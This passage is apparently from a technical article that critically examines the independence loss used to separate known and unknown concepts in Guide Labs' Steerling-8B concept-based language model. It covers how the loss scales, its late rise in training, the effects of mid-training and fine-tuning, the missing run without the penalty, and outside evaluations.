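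Like other correlation penalties, this one penalizes the correct representation when a known and an unknown property are correlated, as formal tone and long sentences tend to be.

Madsen and colleagues chose a linear measure because the output layer is linear. If $C$ is the cross-covariance of $\hat k$ and $\hat u$, and $w$ contains the output layer's weights for one token, then the covariance between the known and unknown contributions to that token's score is

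$$w^{\top}Cw.$$

This is zero for every token when $C$ is zero. The two contributions then have no linear overlap, which Madsen and colleagues consider exactly what attribution to concepts requires. The unknown part can still carry known information nonlinearly, like the free coordinate in the previous section that was 1 for cats and either 0 or 2 for dogs.

### What the number measures

If $C$ is the sample covariance with the usual division by $M-1$, the loss becomes

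$$\mathcal L_{\text{indep}}=\frac{M-1}{d^2}\,\lVert C\rVert_F^2 .$$

The value therefore depends on the number of tokens, the width of the model and the size of the activations. Unlike a correlation, it has no fixed upper limit. Halving both $\hat k$ and $\hat u$ divides it by 16, which is the rescaling problem with XCov.

Sampling noise also keeps the value above zero. For independent representations and independently drawn tokens, the average loss is the mean variance of the known coordinates times the mean variance of the unknown ones. This average does not fall as the batch grows, because the factor $M-1$ cancels the usual reduction in noise.

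An artificial example shows how hard the number is to interpret. Suppose the known coordinates are uncorrelated Gaussian variables with variance one, and the unknown coordinates also have an average variance of one. A batch has 8,192 hidden tokens, equivalent to four full sequences with half their tokens hidden. The table gives the average loss at the widths of Steerling-8B and the smallest model in Guide Labs' scaling study.

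| Relation between the two representations | Width 320 | Width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Unknown is a linear function of known | 26.6 | 3.0 |

At the larger width, complete linear redundancy produces only three times the loss that independence does. If the activations were half as large, these losses would be 0.19 and 0.06. Steerling-8B's loss was 1.907 at the end of pretraining and 1.546 at the end of mid-training. Both values could therefore be consistent with good or poor separation, depending on variances that the report does not give alongside them. Linear CKA would remove the dependence on activation scale because it divides by the size of each representation.

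### The loss falls in small models

Madsen and colleagues trained a series of smaller models to find out how the independence loss changes with scale. Some used the same diffusion method as Steerling-8B, and others used standard next-token prediction. In both groups, models trained with more compute had a lower loss.

They then fitted two curves to the diffusion models and extrapolated them to Steerling-8B. One used only total training compute, and the other used the numbers of parameters and training tokens separately. The table gives each curve's $R^2$, the share of variation among the small models that it explains.

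| Fit | $R^2$ | Predicted loss | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute only | 0.749 | 2.157 | 1.550 |
| Parameters and tokens | 0.937 | 0.624 | 1.550 |

The claim in the report's summary that the loss was lower than predicted holds only for the compute-only fit. The loss was about two and a half times as high as the better-fitting curve predicted. Neither extrapolation is reliable, because Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much compute as the largest budget in the small-scale study. Both fits also left the loss's eventual floor very uncertain, with 90% intervals of 0 to 3.7 and 0 to 1.9.

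The decline is weaker evidence of separation than it appears. In the artificial case above, the loss for a completely redundant representation fell from 26.6 to 3.0 only because the model became wider. Madsen and colleagues found that the independence loss improved mainly with the number of parameters, and their larger models were also wider. Part of the decline may therefore come from the division by $d^2$.

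The loss also depends heavily on when in training it is measured. The small models ended with an *annealing* phase, in which the learning rate fell to zero, the models came to rely on their own predicted concepts, and only the most active concepts remained in use. The loss was between 30 and 80 before this phase and between 5 and 20 after it. In individual models it fell by a factor of three to ten, although the weight of the penalty stayed the same throughout.

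### The late rise

Steerling-8B's main training run covered 1.2 trillion tokens. The independence loss stayed low for about two thirds of the run, then rose sharply to a peak of about 2.7 and ended at 1.907.

Madsen and colleagues attribute the rise to two training schedules. One controlled *masking*, the share of tokens the model had to fill in. The centre of its range moved from 20% to 80% over the run, so the model had less and less context.

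The other schedule controlled *teacher forcing*. A new network's concept predictions are unreliable, so training at first replaced $\hat k$ with the version implied by the labels and $\hat u$ with the exact remainder. The probability of replacement then fell from 1 to 0.5. It reached 0.5 by the halfway point for the known concepts and by the end of the run for the unknown ones. According to Madsen and colleagues, the model came to depend more on its own predictions just as the masking made those predictions harder, and the known and unknown concepts ended up encoding overlapping information.

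This explanation fits the timing, but no experiment varied the schedules in the full-size model. Teacher forcing for the known concepts had also reached its final level well before the rise began, so that change alone is unlikely to have triggered the rise.

Larger activations may also have raised the loss. Over the same period, the known and unknown concepts' combined share of the output, measured by the absolute size of their contributions to the scores, rose to about 0.85, while the residual's share fell. If $\hat u$ grew as this happened, the loss would have risen even without any change in correlation. Tripling the size of $\hat u$ is enough to multiply the loss by nine.

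The number of hidden tokens may also have contributed to the rise, since the loss grows with $M$ when the true covariance is not zero. If the validation batches followed the masking schedule, they contained more hidden tokens late in the run. This effect is probably too small to explain most of it.

Madsen and colleagues say that the problem was not visible in their small-scale ablations, which used models with about one billion parameters. But in those ablations they tracked five other metrics and not the independence loss. They also used far fewer tokens, so the ablations were a poor test for a problem that appeared only late in a long run.

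### Mid-training and fine-tuning

Guide Labs then trained the model on another 150 billion tokens, partly to repair this problem. While teacher forcing put the exact remainder in place of $\hat u$, the original penalty also covered information that the unknown concepts had missed. Once the model used only its own predictions, that information could stay in the residual $\varepsilon$ without penalty. Madsen and colleagues therefore added a second term, which applies the same formula to $\varepsilon$ and the known part $\hat k$, and gave each term half the original weight.

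The independence loss fell from 1.907 to 1.546, or 19%, and Madsen and colleagues attribute the drop to the two-term penalty. The evidence for this is weak, because the reported metric covers only $\hat u$ and $\hat k$, and the weight on that term had just been halved. They do not report a corresponding value for the residual, which was the reason they added the new term.

At the same time, masking returned to a uniform schedule, teacher forcing ended, the learning rate fell to zero, and the training data included more code and mathematics. The model also kept only its 32 most active known concepts and 128 most active unknown ones at each position. In the small models, similar changes had reduced the loss much more without a second term.

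The improvement disappeared after fine-tuning on instructions and answers. The loss rose to 2.863, above its peak in the main run, although the two-term penalty was still in place. Madsen and colleagues hypothesize that concepts may be harder to predict in conversations, where an answer can differ greatly from the question before it. The combined share of the known and unknown concepts rose again, from 0.876 to 0.893, so larger activations could have contributed here as well.

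### No run without the penalty

The appendices don't include the most useful comparison, which would be between two models that differ only in whether they have the penalty. The seven ablations vary the block size, the masking schedule, the number of unknown concepts, how the model stores them, the residual, and the two teacher-forcing schedules, but the penalty's weight is 1.0 in all of them.

These measurements therefore cannot isolate the penalty's effect. Without the penalty, the loss might have been much higher, or the reconstruction target might have kept $\hat u$ and $\hat k$ separate anyway, since that target already subtracts the known part. The fall with scale doesn't show which, because every model with a concept module was trained with the penalty.

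### Are the unknown concepts separate from one another?

The independence loss does not address this question because it depends only on the sum $\hat u$, and different sets of activations can produce the same sum. Two unknown concepts could always be active together, or each could mix several properties of the text, without affecting the loss.

The storage method makes such overlap more likely. To save memory, Guide Labs stores the table of unknown directions as a product of two smaller tables with an inner width of 256. All 101,196 directions therefore lie in a space of at most 256 dimensions, so most of them must be combinations of others. Limiting the model to 128 active unknown concepts may encourage specialisation, but that would be due to sparsity, not the covariance penalty.

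Some unknown concepts look specialised. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes one for British spelling, one for "you" in six languages, and others for typing errors and broken characters. These examples suggest that a model can learn recognisable concepts without labels. But they are a selection, and the company does not compare them with concepts from a model trained without the penalty.

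### Outside tests

Researchers outside Guide Labs have studied the released model, but they have not tested whether its known and unknown parts are independent. In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) examined how much the model's predictions depend on the known concepts. They made small changes to the model's internal inputs and compared the response of the concept-based hidden state with the responses of the most active known concepts. About 500 concepts accounted for nearly all of the hidden state's response.

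This is evidence that the known concepts are closely tied to the model's predictions. But the calculation left out the unknown concepts, so a model whose unknown concepts duplicated the known ones could have done just as well. The test is also not fully independent of Guide Labs, whose report thanks Pietro Barbiero for feedback.

Barbiero and colleagues also trained small language models on children's stories, using 623 concepts. One model followed Steerling's design. Another let the residual repeat concept information but kept it from influencing how the concept-based part learned. The second model predicted text better. Barbiero and colleagues attributed this to the first model's residual losing capacity because it had to exclude concept information, but they did not test that explanation by removing the penalty.

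Of four designs, the Steerling-like model also showed the weakest average effect on the next token when the researchers changed a concept. The comparison is uneven because they changed concepts in the early layers of that model but directly before the output in the others. On another test, which measured the probability of words associated with a group of concepts, the Steerling-like model showed the sharpest contrast between suppressing the group and adding it.

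*Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) uses Steerling-8B to study why examples in a prompt can make a model overconfident. The largest changes were in concepts for procedures and general reasoning rather than medical ones. The paper shows a use for the known concepts but does not test what the unknown ones contain.

Barbiero and colleagues described Steerling-8B in June 2026 as the largest concept-based model available, and Madsen and colleagues say earlier models of this kind were substantially smaller. The late rise has appeared in one training run, and there is no comparable model in which to check whether it would happen again.
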